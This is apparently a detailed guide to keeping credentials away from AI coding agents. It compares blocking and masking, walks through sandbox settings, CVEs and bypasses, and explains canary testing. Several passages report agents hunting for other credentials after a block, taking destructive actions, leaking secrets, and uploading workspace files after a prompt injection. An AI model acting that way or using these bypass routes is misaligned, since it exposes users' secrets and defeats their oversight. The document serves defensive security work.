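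*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, with and without limits on network access, file changes and administrator rights. The strictest policy lowered success rates by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and raised the cost per task by 16% to 167%. It made seven tasks impossible. On the other 82, agents hardly ever stopped early, but more runs timed out or ended with a wrong solution. In two tasks that the researchers examined closely, almost all of the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source when the agent couldn't download it. Those workarounds stayed within the policy, so persistence isn't always a security problem.

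The losses were also predictable. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked under the policy, the success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A developer can check for likely problems by running the project's usual build and test commands inside the sandbox before giving the agent a task. If those commands fail, the agent will probably struggle.

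Neither study blocked a credential file and counted what the agent did next. The faults in Chen and colleagues' experiment affected source code, packages and the sandbox itself, and Davidovich and colleagues left every file readable. Dhuri's experiment, which left stronger tokens within the agents' reach, comes closer to such a test. The agents rarely attempted anything forbidden, and no secret reached the application's code.

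Developers' own reports describe the behaviour but give few rates. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its Mythos Preview model, reports that the model searched for credentials and obtained several. Anthropic found that the later Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. When it monitored Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found unwanted actions aimed at finishing the user's task in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is normally a single model response, and one task can take hundreds, so this figure can't be compared with Chen and colleagues' rates per run.

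The evidence that agents search for other credentials after a block is therefore limited, but it shows that some do. That is reason enough to block stronger credentials nearby whenever blocking or narrowing one that the agent would try to use.

The wording of a refusal may also help. Joshi argues that a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds, and recommends a message that identifies who or what refused, confirms that the action didn't happen and, for firm rules, forbids workarounds. Joshi's catalogue still lists the effect of such wording on model behavior as an open question. An operating-system error includes none of this information, so a line in `AGENTS.md` about blocked files should also tell the agent to stop and report when a task needs one.

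### Why developers leave the sandbox off

Strict blocking doesn't protect credentials if it leads the developer to abandon the sandbox. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people before building a sandbox for Macs. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38.2%) ran them in an isolated environment, 7 (10.3%) had stopped doing so, and 35 (51.5%) never had.

Of the 35 respondents who had never used one, 21 said they had never considered it. Respondents could choose several reasons: 11 knew of no good options, 9 thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort, 7 considered their agent's built-in sandbox sufficient, and 4 had looked into it and found it too difficult. Some of the 7 who relied on a built-in sandbox may have had protection that the survey's headline figure doesn't count, or the sandbox may have been off, as Claude Code's is by default.

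People who had used sandboxes described more practical problems. Of the 33 current and former users, 8 had trouble with networking, 8 had to set up their tools and logins from scratch, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty. Of the seven who had stopped, six said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

The sample is small and came largely from Prasakis's professional network, a Zurich start-up community and groups at Georgia Tech. A third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis expects real adoption to be lower. The survey didn't ask about blocking or masking, but the complaint about logins is relevant to both, because blocking takes logins away and masking can restore some of them with more set-up. Few of the five sandboxes that Prasakis compared had ready-made support for masking, and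 only Docker Sandboxes had a built-in store for secrets of the user's choice.

### Blocking and masking compared

| | Blocking | Masking |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of the value | No usable value in the sandbox | A placeholder in the sandbox, though a service's response could return the real value |
| Power to act | None with that credential | Everything the credential permits on the bound hosts |
| Tools that keep working | Those that don't need the login | Also those that send the credential over HTTPS through the proxy, and some AWS tools |
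| Set-up effort | A file path or variable name | A host list, TLS termination, a trusted certificate authority and sometimes a text pattern |
| Added trusted parts | None beyond the sandbox | The proxy, its certificate authority and the place where it gets the real value |
| Behaviour when misconfigured | A missed file or copy stays readable, and an over-broad rule breaks tasks | A login usually fails, but a missed pattern can expose the file, and a missing host list can send the value to every allowed domain |

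Blocking is the better default because it needs fewer parts to work correctly and leaves the agent with less power. Masking is worth the extra parts when the agent has to use a service repeatedly and the credential is narrow enough that the worst outcome is tolerable.

### Treatments for the five credentials

Suppose the agent's regular work on the example machine is to change the shop's code, install its packages, run its tests and open pull requests.

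| Credential | Treatment |
|---|---|
| GitHub token | Replace it with a token for the shop's repository, and mask that token |
| npm token | Replace it with a read-only token, and mask that token |
| AWS key pair | Block it |
| SSH private key | Block it |
| Database password | Put a development password in `.env`, and keep the real one out of the project |

The agent needs the GitHub token to open pull requests, and `gh` sends it in a form that the proxy can replace. Limiting the token to one repository prevents an injected instruction from making the agent publish the user's other private code. The developer can also have GitHub require a review before changes reach the main branch. `git push` over HTTPS connects to `github.com`, so the developer either tests that the proxy recognises git's encoded login and then adds that host, or pushes by hand. On a Mac, Claude Code blocks a masked file,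 so the simplest solution is to open the pull request from an ordinary terminal.

The npm token is the clearest case for reducing a credential's permissions before masking it. Installing packages runs other people's code. If the masked token allows publishing, a malicious install script in the sandbox could use it through the proxy to publish packages, much as the Shai-Hulud worm published packages with stolen tokens. If the token were read-only, npm would reject the attempt. The developer binds the token to `registry.npmjs.org`, blocks access to any shell start-up file that contains a copy of it, and publishes new versions without the agent.

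The shop's everyday tests can use a simulated AWS service, so the agent gains little from the real keys, and their misuse could cause harm such as deleted data and large bills. If a later task requires files from the storage bucket, the developer can mask temporary keys for a role that can only read that bucket, then remove them afterward.

The developer blocks the SSH key file because a placeholder can't replace the key and git can use HTTPS instead. The key may also open production servers, where a single command could do serious damage, so the developer logs in to servers personally.

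The proxy can't supply the real database password, so the developer puts a test database's password in `.env`. The agent can then read the file and run the application normally. In *Keeping secrets from Claude Code*, McCanna similarly recommends running the agent in a container with its own `.env` files and using different secrets in production.

If the real password has to stay in the project for now, McCanna also suggests running the whole harness under a separate user account and making `.env` readable only by its owner. The operating system then stops both the harness's file tools and its shell commands from reading the file. Copies of the application that the agent starts can't read it either, so tests that use the database will fail until the developer provides a test password.

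## How these protections are bypassed, and how the gaps are closed

Blocking and masking protect a credential only from programs inside the sandbox, and only in the places the rules name. A helper program outside the sandbox can open the real `hosts.yml`, and an agent inside it can read a forgotten copy of `.env` that no rule covers. The table groups the known weaknesses by the layer that fails.

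| Layer | What stays exposed | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Real files and variables, to tools that run outside the sandbox | Blocking and masking |
| Exits | Everything the user can access, to a command that leaves the sandbox | Blocking and masking |
| Identity | Copies of the credential that no rule names | Blocking and masking |
| Isolation | Blocked files, and ways to run code outside the sandbox later | Blocking at once, masking later |
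| Network | Any readable data, to hosts that nobody approved | Mainly credentials that are neither blocked nor masked |
| Destination | The real value, after the proxy has sent it to an approved host | Masking |

### What 290 public reports show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) draws on 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blog posts and the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand to define their categories, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

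In 207 of the reports, someone had suffered confirmed harm or demonstrated an attack. Of these, 44% involved overwritten files, 39% deleted files, and 17% leaked secrets, including API keys, `.env` files and SSH credentials. Among reports that made clear whether the user had noticed the harm, 8% of users never had, typically in cases where credentials were silently stolen. Agents also destroyed credentials. One corrupted a settings file while installing an MCP server, then deleted the file and every token in it.

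People seldom report uneventful sessions, so these percentages don't measure how often agents leak secrets. The causes are more useful to a defender. A report could have several causes, and limits of the harness contributed to 218 of the 290 reports. In 77, a rule covered the built-in file tools but not the shell. In 52, a filter checked a command's text but not its effect. In 41, the sandbox blocked legitimate commands or left sensitive files readable.

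### Coverage: tools outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox has the opposite gap to the one in those 77 reports, because it covers shell commands but not other tools. Besides the file tools, Anthropic says the sandbox doesn't cover hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in a session), local MCP servers, the language servers that analyse code, and small helpers such as the status line command. The hooks, servers and helpers run with the user's full access. Any of them can read the real contents of a file that a `credentials` entry blocks or masks, and any output they send to the model can include the credential.

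Network limits can have the same gap. In Claude Code, `allowedDomains` doesn't restrict WebFetch, the built-in tool for reading web pages. GitHub warns that the firewall around its Copilot cloud agent covers only processes the agent starts through its Bash tool, so it doesn't cover MCP servers or the project's set-up steps.

Joshi recommends checking every argument that can hold a path in every tool in a harness. A check that inspects only the usual argument can miss a hidden file if its path is in another argument or is written as a relative path or a file URL.

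In Claude Code, a "Read deny" permission rule stops the file tools from reading credential files, and `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` removes credentials from the environment variables passed to subprocesses. Neither stops a hook or an MCP server from opening a credential file. To prevent that, the developer has to run the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime, the open-source package that Anthropic built the shell sandbox on. The runtime applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap limits to file tools, hooks and MCP servers as to shell commands.

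The outer boundary needs its own configuration. If the runtime finds no settings file in the default location, it still starts, but it blocks network access and limits writes to a few directories. Anthropic therefore warns that a clean start doesn't prove the settings loaded. Isolation also doesn't change what Claude Code sends to the model, so a credential file readable inside the boundary can still end up in the model's context.

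### Exits: retries, exemptions and a sandbox that doesn't start

Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses, and none had a sandbox that was both on by default and without an option to run commands outside it. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code's Copilot left the sandbox off unless the user turned it on. Codex and Cursor turned it on by default but could offer to rerun a failed command outside it. OpenCode had no sandbox.

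When Claude Code's sandbox blocks a command, Claude may retry the command outside. The retried command can read the real credential files, whether the settings block or mask them, and Claude Code no longer removes or replaces the listed variables. The permission mode normally decides who approves the retry:

| Permission mode | Who approves a retry outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic approval of edits (`acceptEdits`) | The user |
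| Auto | A classifier model |
| `dontAsk` | Nobody, because Claude Code refuses the retry |
| `bypassPermissions` | Nobody, because Claude Code runs it without asking |

An allow rule can accidentally let a command run outside the sandbox without a prompt. If a developer allows `curl` commands to avoid repeated prompts, expecting them to run in the sandbox, the same rule also approves a retry of `curl` outside it, according to Anthropic.

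Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` disables these retries. A developer who wants to keep them can add an "ask" rule for `Bash(dangerouslyDisableSandbox:true)`, which triggers a prompt even if an allow rule matches.

Commands on the `excludedCommands` list always run outside the sandbox, even with retries turned off. Anthropic calls this list "a convenience, not a security boundary". Claude Code applies it only when every command in a line matches, so an entry for `docker *` doesn't take `npm ci && docker build .` out of the sandbox. If a tool fails only because it needs one more directory or host, adding that directory to `allowWrite` or that host to `allowedDomains` lets the tool run inside the sandbox.

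A repository's settings can also add exemptions. If `allowUnsandboxedCommands` is `false` in managed settings, or in settings passed with `--settings`, Claude Code treats the sandbox as "admin-required" and, since v2.1.285, ignores repository settings that loosen it, including exemptions. Setting it to `false` in the user's own settings file turns off retries but leaves the repository's exemptions in force. An organisation can't stop its developers from adding exemptions in their own settings, because `excludedCommands` has no managed-only lock.

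The protections can also be bypassed when the sandbox can't start, and `failIfUnavailable` closes this gap. With this setting on, if the sandbox passes the start-up check but then fails to initialise, the session continues but Claude Code refuses each sandboxed command. On native Windows, which the sandbox doesn't support, Claude Code exits at start-up if the setting is on, so the developer has to use WSL2 or a container.

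The user can also bypass the sandbox without noticing. A command typed after `!` at Claude Code's prompt usually runs outside it, and Claude Code adds the output to the session. A developer who prints `.env` this way sends the real password to the model.

Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers to leave the sandbox push people to turn it off. Their alternative is YoloFS, a Linux file system that prompts the user about an individual file when a program tries to open it. If a malicious dependency tries to read an SSH key during a build, the user sees a prompt about that key rather than about an innocent-looking build command. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS matched the usual 99% success rate with fewer interruptions. The user can still give the wrong answer, and a program that gets permission receives the real key.

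### Identity: one secret in several places

A rule names a path or a variable, but the same secret may exist elsewhere, such as in a backup copy. If somebody once committed `.env`, its password stays in the project's `.git` directory after they delete the file. The same GitHub token may be in both `GH_TOKEN` and `GITHUB_TOKEN`, so removing one variable leaves the other. A "mask" entry has the same limit as a "deny" entry, because it replaces the value only in the file or variable it names.

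A credential file can also be readable through a path that the rule doesn't cover. Joshi points out that a sandbox profile matches paths and operations and doesn't track individual files. If the profile blocks reading a credential file but allows renaming it, a program could rename the file and read it under the new name. Renaming a parent directory can have the same effect. A hard link, which is a second name for the same file, can also leave it readable if somebody made the link earlier.

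Joshi's remedy is to deny any attempt to create, rename or remove the protected path or its parent directories, even if the path doesn't exist yet. Following a link should also never add its target to the list of allowed paths. Joshi marks these rules as believed rather than tested, so although they are sound design advice, they still need checking in each sandbox.

On the example machine, Claude Code's default write limits already stop sandboxed commands from moving `~/.aws/credentials`. The project's `.env` is more exposed because commands can write in the project directory. A developer who blocks `.env` with `denyRead` should also add its path to `denyWrite`. Codex's `deny` blocks both reads and writes.

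Two publicly catalogued security flaws (CVEs) let Claude Code bypass its deny rules through symbolic links, which are files that point to another path. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) describes a flaw that let Claude Code read a denied file through a link it could access. Four months later, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) described the same kind of failure in versions before 2.1.7. Updating Claude Code closes both flaws.

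A rule can also fail because of how its path is written. Anthropic notes that before v2.1.224, Claude could still read files under a denied directory if the rule ended in a slash. Braces don't list alternatives in a sandbox path, so `~/data/{keys,tokens}` protects a directory literally named `{keys,tokens}`, not the separate `keys` and `tokens` directories the developer probably meant. On macOS before v2.1.236, a broad `allowRead` entry could restore access to files that a wildcard had denied. Using exact paths and a current version avoids all three problems.

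Even if the agent can't read the home directory, the developer has to search the project, including its git history, for copies of credentials. If they might have missed one, they can replace the credential, which makes the old copies useless.

### Weakened isolation: the disabled file system layer

The setting `filesystem.disabled` turns off the sandbox's file layer and leaves the network limits on. File denials then stop working, but masks don't.

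| Entry in `credentials` | File layer on | File layer off |
|---|---|---|
| File, "deny" | No access | The real file |
| File, "mask", on Linux or WSL2 | A copy with the placeholder | A copy with the placeholder |
| File, "mask", on macOS | No access | No access, unless the pattern matches nothing and the default warning applies |
| Variable, "deny" | Removed | Removed |
| Variable, "mask" | The placeholder | The placeholder |

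The table applies only to entries that Claude Code could mask. If Claude Code fell back to blocking an entry, for example because it names a directory, that entry will probably fail like any other "deny" entry.

With the file layer off, the remaining masks may not protect the credential for long, because a sandboxed command can change shell start-up files, programs the user runs every day or `~/.claude/settings.json`. Code added there can later run outside the sandbox and read the real credentials. Anthropic advises turning the layer off only for workloads the user trusts not to widen their own access. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` keeps the layer on, whatever the settings files contain.

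Sandboxed code can escape by writing to a file that another program later runs or loads as configuration. The sandbox therefore stops commands from writing to Claude Code's settings, git hooks, shell start-up files in the project and similar paths. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), this protection on Linux once missed a project's `settings.json` if the file didn't exist at start-up. Malicious code in the sandbox could create the file and add commands that ran with the user's full access at the next start. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) rates the severity 7.7 (high) and lists 2.1.2 as the first fixed version.

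On Linux, the separate sandbox runtime still lists the paths to protect only once, at launch, so the list doesn't cover a repository that the agent clones or creates during the session. Anthropic recommends reviewing the files in such a repository after an unattended run, before anything outside the sandbox uses them.

Connections to system services, such as Docker's socket, can bypass the file rules without changing any file. On Linux, the `/sandbox` panel shows when the optional filter that blocks Unix sockets is missing. On macOS, `allowAppleEvents` lets a sandboxed command start other applications outside the sandbox. Some browsers need `allowNestedUserNamespaces` on Linux, but it weakens the sandbox so much that Anthropic tells users not to rely on any of the sandbox's restrictions, including credential entries, against a malicious command.

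A developer can put the main settings for coverage, exits and isolation in one file and pass it with `--settings`, which also makes the sandbox admin-required:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(~/.aws/credentials)", "Read(~/.ssh/**)"]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": { "disabled": false },
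    "network": { "allowAllUnixSockets": false }
  }
}
```

The two `Read` rules apply to both the file tools and sandboxed commands. The file doesn't limit hooks or MCP servers, and it doesn't cancel exemptions in the developer's own settings. Adding `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` protects environment variables from hooks and MCP servers, but it turns off automatic approval of sandboxed commands, so the developer will see more prompts.

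### Network: broad allowlists and faulty filters

The domain allowlist is the last defence for a credential that the developer forgot to protect. If that filter fails, blocked and masked values normally stay hidden, but the full contents of an unprotected `.env` file can leave the machine.

A broad allowlist weakens this defence even when the filter works. GitHub's recommended list for Copilot, which is on by default, includes container registries and the package registries of more than ten programming languages. Many of these services accept uploads from anyone with an account. GitHub lets administrators restrict an entry they add to one path on a host, such as a single project's packages. Claude Code's entries can specify a port but not a path.

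Claude Code's proxy allows or blocks connections based on the hostname the program supplies, so Anthropic warns that sandboxed code may be able to reach hosts outside the allowed list. Setting `tlsTerminate` doesn't add a content filter. For stronger control, an organisation can run its own inspecting proxy, but Claude Code stops applying its domain lists to traffic that proxy handles, so the proxy has to do all the filtering. Claude Code uses separate ports for HTTP and SOCKS, a more general proxy protocol. If the organisation redirects only one, its proxy doesn't inspect traffic sent to the other.

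An allowed name can also resolve to an unexpected address. Many cloud machines can request temporary credentials from a metadata service at a fixed local address, without reading a credential file. Before v2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to. It now refuses names that resolve only to local addresses, including the metadata service's, unless the user allows the address. The check doesn't apply to connections that go through a company's upstream proxy.

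The network filter has also failed. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), Anthropic's sandbox runtime didn't properly enforce its network limits when the policy listed no allowed domains, so the strictest policy could leave the network open. Version 0.0.16 fixed the fault. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) rates its severity at a low 1.8 out of 10, but a user who relied on the empty list to protect readable credentials could have had them all stolen.

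SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that Claude Code had the same fault and received the fix on 26 November 2025. The CVE named only the runtime library. The security researcher Aonan Guan objected that teams using Claude Code had no way to know their network sandbox had effectively been off.

Guan reported a second fault, which could redirect traffic to unauthorised destinations, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026). Guan dates it to the sandbox's general release on 20 October 2025. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it had found the problem itself and shipped the fix in v2.1.88 on 31 March 2026, three days before Guan's report, but Guan gives v2.1.90 as the first fixed version. The fault had no CVE number of its own, and Guan says the release notes didn't mention it, so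 a team that updates only when an advisory appears would have missed the fix.

WebFetch has its own domain check, which has also failed. OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026) describes a flaw, rated 7.1 in severity, that allowed automatic requests to domains controlled by an attacker. A strict sandbox allowlist would not have stopped these requests, because it doesn't apply to WebFetch.

### Approved destinations that disclose what they receive

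A request can pass every network check and still deliver data to an attacker. InfoQ (2026) describes a case in Claude Cowork where a malicious file caused Claude to upload files from the user's workspace to an attacker's account through Anthropic's Files API. The upload passed the destination check because Cowork must be able to contact `api.anthropic.com`.

Anthropic closed the gap with a proxy that accepts only the session token issued to that virtual machine. The proxy also blocks headers that would make the server fetch data itself. Checking the account as well as the host is useful for any masking proxy. Overwriting the authentication header has a similar effect, because the files would go to the user's own account.

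Filtering responses doesn't fully protect a credential that an approved service sends back. Varlock's filter, like Docker's, can miss a secret that the service has altered. Varlock's documentation advises developers to assume that an agent can recover a secret from any host that sends it back, and to bind each secret only to hosts they trust not to send it back.

A proxy that replaces placeholders only in headers won't insert the real key into the text of an email or issue. Varlock's *Proxy routing rules* describes this as the default, and the developer has to name any other part of a request that needs the replacement.

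Gondolin, a virtual-machine sandbox from Earendil Works, also replaces placeholders only in headers by default. If a program sends a placeholder to a host that isn't approved for that secret, Gondolin blocks the request. Claude Code instead leaves the placeholder in the request. This keeps the secret safe but gives the developer less warning that a program tried to send it.

Even if replacement is restricted to headers, anyone who can read the service's logs can copy the token if the service records full request headers. A token that expires within an hour limits how long the copy works.

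## Testing the protection and responding to an exposure

Many of these failures are silent, so the developer has to test for them. The tests use fake credentials (canaries), because a failed test with a live credential would expose it.

### Making and placing canaries

Each canary should be unique so that a leaked value can be traced to its source. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a benchmark in which each canary combines the credential type with a suffix of six random letters and digits. With about 2.2 billion possible suffixes, a leaked canary can be traced to a single task. The benchmark puts the canaries where real values would be, in files such as `.env`, and searches nine output channels for them.

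The example machine could use these values:

```text
~/.config/gh/hosts.yml    CANARY_GITHUB_k3v9qa
NPM_TOKEN                 CANARY_NPM_x81tde
~/.aws/credentials        CANARY_AWS_p5w0zn
~/.ssh/id_ed25519         CANARY_SSH_b7m2yc
~/code/shop/.env          CANARY_DB_r4j6hu
```

A backup such as `.env.bak` gets its own canary. The easiest way to keep real credentials out of the test is to create a second user account on the machine, with the same settings and only canaries in its home directory. Rules that begin with `~/` then apply to the test account's files.

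Every one of these canary values begins with the word "CANARY", so an agent could probably distinguish them from genuine values by their form, although the benchmark's paper says it can't. This doesn't matter when testing an operating-system rule, because the rule ignores the file's contents, but it could matter when testing whether an agent chooses to use a credential. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) notes that a canary made from a template can be identified by its prefix, checksum, length or the randomness of its characters.

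After each test, the developer searches the session transcript, the project's files and any server logs for the canaries. A plain text search misses encoded copies, such as the base64 login that git sends over HTTPS, so the search should include the encodings that the tested tools use.

A canary can also stay in place permanently as an alarm. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so any use is a clear warning, even if the original theft went unnoticed (*PHANTOM*, 2026). Someone must be able to detect that use, for example because the canary is a login that a monitored service records. If a machine has five real credentials and five convincing canaries, a thief who tries one at random has a 50% chance of setting off the alarm. The chance falls if the thief can tell which ones are real.

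### Positive and negative controls

A test that only checks for leaks can pass for the wrong reason. If the sandbox has no network connection, no canary reaches another server, but the agent can't do its work either. A positive control checks that permitted actions still work, which for masking means that an approved request arrives with the real value. Negative controls check that the real value is absent everywhere else, including files, variables and requests to other hosts.

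GitHub can't serve as the positive control in a canary test, because it rejects both the canary and the placeholder. The tester can instead set up two HTTPS test hosts, here called `approved.example.com` and `other.example.com`, that log the headers they receive. The approved host should reply only "yes" or "no", because repeating the header would send the canary back to the sandbox, where it would look like a leak.

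These settings go in the test account's `~/.claude/settings.json`:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["approved.example.com", "other.example.com"],
      "strictAllowlist": true,
      "tlsTerminate": {}
    },
    "credentials": {
      "files": [
        {
          "path": "~/.config/gh/hosts.yml",
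          "mode": "mask",
          "extract": "oauth_token:\\s*(\\S+)",
          "maskDuplicates": true,
          "onExtractNoMatch": "deny",
          "injectHosts": ["approved.example.com"]
        }
      ],
      "envVars": [
        {
          "name": "NPM_TOKEN",
          "mode": "mask",
          "injectHosts": ["approved.example.com"]
        }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The tester adds a similar entry for each of the other files. To test blocking, the tester only needs to change every `mask` to `deny`, because Anthropic says Claude Code ignores the masking fields on a `deny` entry.

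### Expected results on the example machine

Anthropic notes that typing a command at the `!` prompt doesn't test the sandbox, so the tester asks Claude to run each command. It is best to send the requests with `curl` or a short script first, because `gh` can fail certificate checks on macOS for reasons unrelated to masking.

| Test | Blocking, Linux | Blocking, macOS | Masking, Linux | Masking, macOS |
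|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a page from `other.example.com` without a credential | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Connect to a host outside the allowlist | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Print each credential file | An error or an empty file | "Operation not permitted" | A copy with a placeholder | "Operation not permitted" |
| Print `NPM_TOKEN` | Nothing | Nothing | A placeholder | A placeholder |
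| Send the token in `hosts.yml` to `approved.example.com` | No token to send | No token to send | The canary arrives | No token to send |
| Send `NPM_TOKEN` to `approved.example.com` | No token to send | No token to send | The canary arrives | The canary arrives |
| Send `NPM_TOKEN` to `other.example.com` | No token to send | No token to send | The placeholder arrives | The placeholder arrives |

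If a canary appears when Claude prints a file or variable, the protection has failed open. If the approved host receives a placeholder, the protection has failed closed, probably because TLS termination is off or the host's name doesn't match `injectHosts`.

The Read tool needs its own test. With these settings alone, it returns the canary in all four columns. After adding a Read deny rule, the tester checks that the rule blocks the tool, then repeats the file test on Linux in case the rule also blocks the placeholder copy.

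The test hosts show that the proxy works, but not that `gh` or AWS accepts the result. The AWS secret key is never sent in a request, so the developer can't check for it at a test host. To test `gh` and AWS, the developer can use a throwaway token and key pair from empty test accounts, then revoke them.

An exercise in Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) shows why one blocked read doesn't prove that a file is protected. The reader puts a canary in `.env`, adds a "Read deny" rule and leaves the sandbox off. Claude Code blocks its Read tool from opening the file, and also blocks `cat .env` because it recognises that command. It then requests approval to run a three-line script, with a prompt that shows the script's name but not the file it opens. If the reader approves, the script prints the canary, and a search then finds it in the plain-text transcript. The same script fails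 when the sandbox is on.

Environment variables need similarly varied tests. According to Soldani, `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` recognises credentials by their names or the format of their values, and it deliberately leaves GitHub tokens in place. A developer who relies on it should plant realistically formatted canaries under several names, including `GH_TOKEN`, and check what a hook or local MCP server receives.

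### Every tool, every name and ordinary work

Joshi turns the advice about path arguments into a test for harness developers. The test goes through the harness's full list of tools and tries a hidden path in every path argument, using three spellings in each permission mode. The harness must refuse or ask for permission each time. Because the test uses the full list, it also covers newly added tools.

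The test also checks 50 or more variants of credential file names against both the sandbox's rules and the file tools' own check. It sets a canary environment variable for each pattern of secret-looking names and confirms that none reaches a command. A developer who only uses a harness can do a smaller version by hand, trying to open a canary file with each file tool and MCP server.

The remaining checks make sure that normal work still succeeds. Joshi describes a change that hid credential files by name as well as by location and passed a security review. When the reviewers tried ordinary tasks, they found three problems:

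- A session opened in a subfolder couldn't read the environment file at the top of the repository.
- The harness refused to open a linked checkout, a second working copy of the same repository, because the project included a package-registry settings file.
- Projects stored under a hidden or synchronised folder lost access to their own environment files.

The review had measured only what the change blocked. Joshi now recommends running a fixed set of ordinary tasks after every security change and comparing the harness's decisions with those it made before the change. On the example machine, these tasks could include building the shop, running its tests from a subfolder and committing a change.

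A test also has to be able to fail. Joshi's method is to deliberately introduce a small mistake and confirm that the tests catch it. Here, the developer can remove the entry for `hosts.yml` and check that the test then finds the canary.

Updates can change the results. Soldani lists 63 Claude Code releases, from 2.1.154 to 2.1.319, that changed documented behaviour, and recommends repeating important security tests every quarter. On a machine with live credentials, it makes sense to repeat the tests in the short table after each update too.

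### The September 2026 vault study

Kenney and colleagues published one of the few tests of this kind with both positive and negative controls. On 27 September 2026, they tested their employer's product, Corvic Security Vault. The vault resembles a proxy that adds a header and uses no placeholder. The agent's code names a connector, such as "GitHub", and the vault adds the credential to requests for that connector's configured host.

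The study consisted of two experiments in a sandboxed Python environment, each with access to one connector. The researchers wrote down the expected result of every probe beforehand.

The first experiment used a connector for FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. It looked for credentials in environment variables, 12 common file locations and mounted secret folders. It also tried to reach cloud metadata services and sent requests to two unrelated APIs and three echo services, which return whatever they receive.

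The second experiment used GitHub. As the positive control, the code requested the logged-in user's identity without supplying a credential, and GitHub returned the identity. The researchers also searched the environment again and sent requests to two echo services and an unrelated API.

All 16 scored probes had the expected security outcome. Five tested whether the vault added credentials only for the right host, and one tested whether the approved GitHub request worked. The other ten covered the process environment, mounted files, disclosure to other sites, visibility of the credential to the code, and cloud metadata, with two probes for each. None of the 20 environment variables contained a recognisable secret, and none of the 12 file locations existed. The echo services received no token. The metadata requests timed out after six seconds, so the services were unreachable at the time,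 but this doesn't prove permanent isolation.

The FRED connector didn't work. The vault was set to put the key in an `Authorization` header, but FRED requires it as a URL parameter, so FRED returned an error saying the key was missing. The researchers still recorded 16 passes because they scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it kept its secret. But the failed login weakens the first experiment. It left no proof that the vault had supplied a credential, so the credential's absence elsewhere is weaker evidence that the vault protected it. Only the GitHub experiment has a complete pair of controls.

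Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats by multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection (through content the agent reads) | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the running environment | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with too many privileges | 20 | 15 |
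| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

Excessive privileges and prompt injection keep the highest scores, as they would with masking. All the scores are the authors' expert judgments; the experiments didn't measure them. The authors say the most valuable next step would be to run an established prompt-injection benchmark against an agent that uses the vault.

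They didn't run repeated trials or test redirects, the capture of renewed OAuth tokens, browser tools or an approved host that an attacker had taken over. They also didn't verify how the vault encrypts its secrets, how it separates customers or whether its audit logs are complete.

The test on the example machine can easily include redirects. The approved host redirects one request to `other.example.com`, and the tester checks the second host's log. The canary must not appear there, even if `curl` follows the redirect.

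### A harness builder's self-assessment

Joshi applied a 30-item checklist to Crewroom. Eleven items held, 14 failed and 5 went untested. The rule on hiding fixed login locations failed because a run produced a counterexample. The paper gives only the verdict for security items that failed, so readers don't learn which tool could read which location. Joshi did not test the related item on renamed files, parent directories and links.

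The totals don't mean that Crewroom is less secure than the Corvic vault. One counterexample was enough to fail an item on Joshi's checklist, and most of the items concern other matters, such as how a session ends or how many times the harness retries a request. The 14 failures came from 12 separate observations. The assessment was also limited, because Joshi was the only assessor, most scenarios ran once, and a script stood in for the model. Still, a builder who knew the rule and had written the test for it found that the harness broke the rule, which is a good reason to test any harness before giving it live credentials.

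### How an exposure shows up

A developer may first learn of a real exposure by noticing a password in the agent's output or finding it in old transcripts and logs. A secret scanner may report it in a commit. The service that uses the password may also record logins from an unfamiliar address, or changes that nobody on the team made.

A real credential value in a transcript is an exposure, and the credential needs to be revoked. Finding a canary or a placeholder requires no revocation, although a canary shows that a rule failed.

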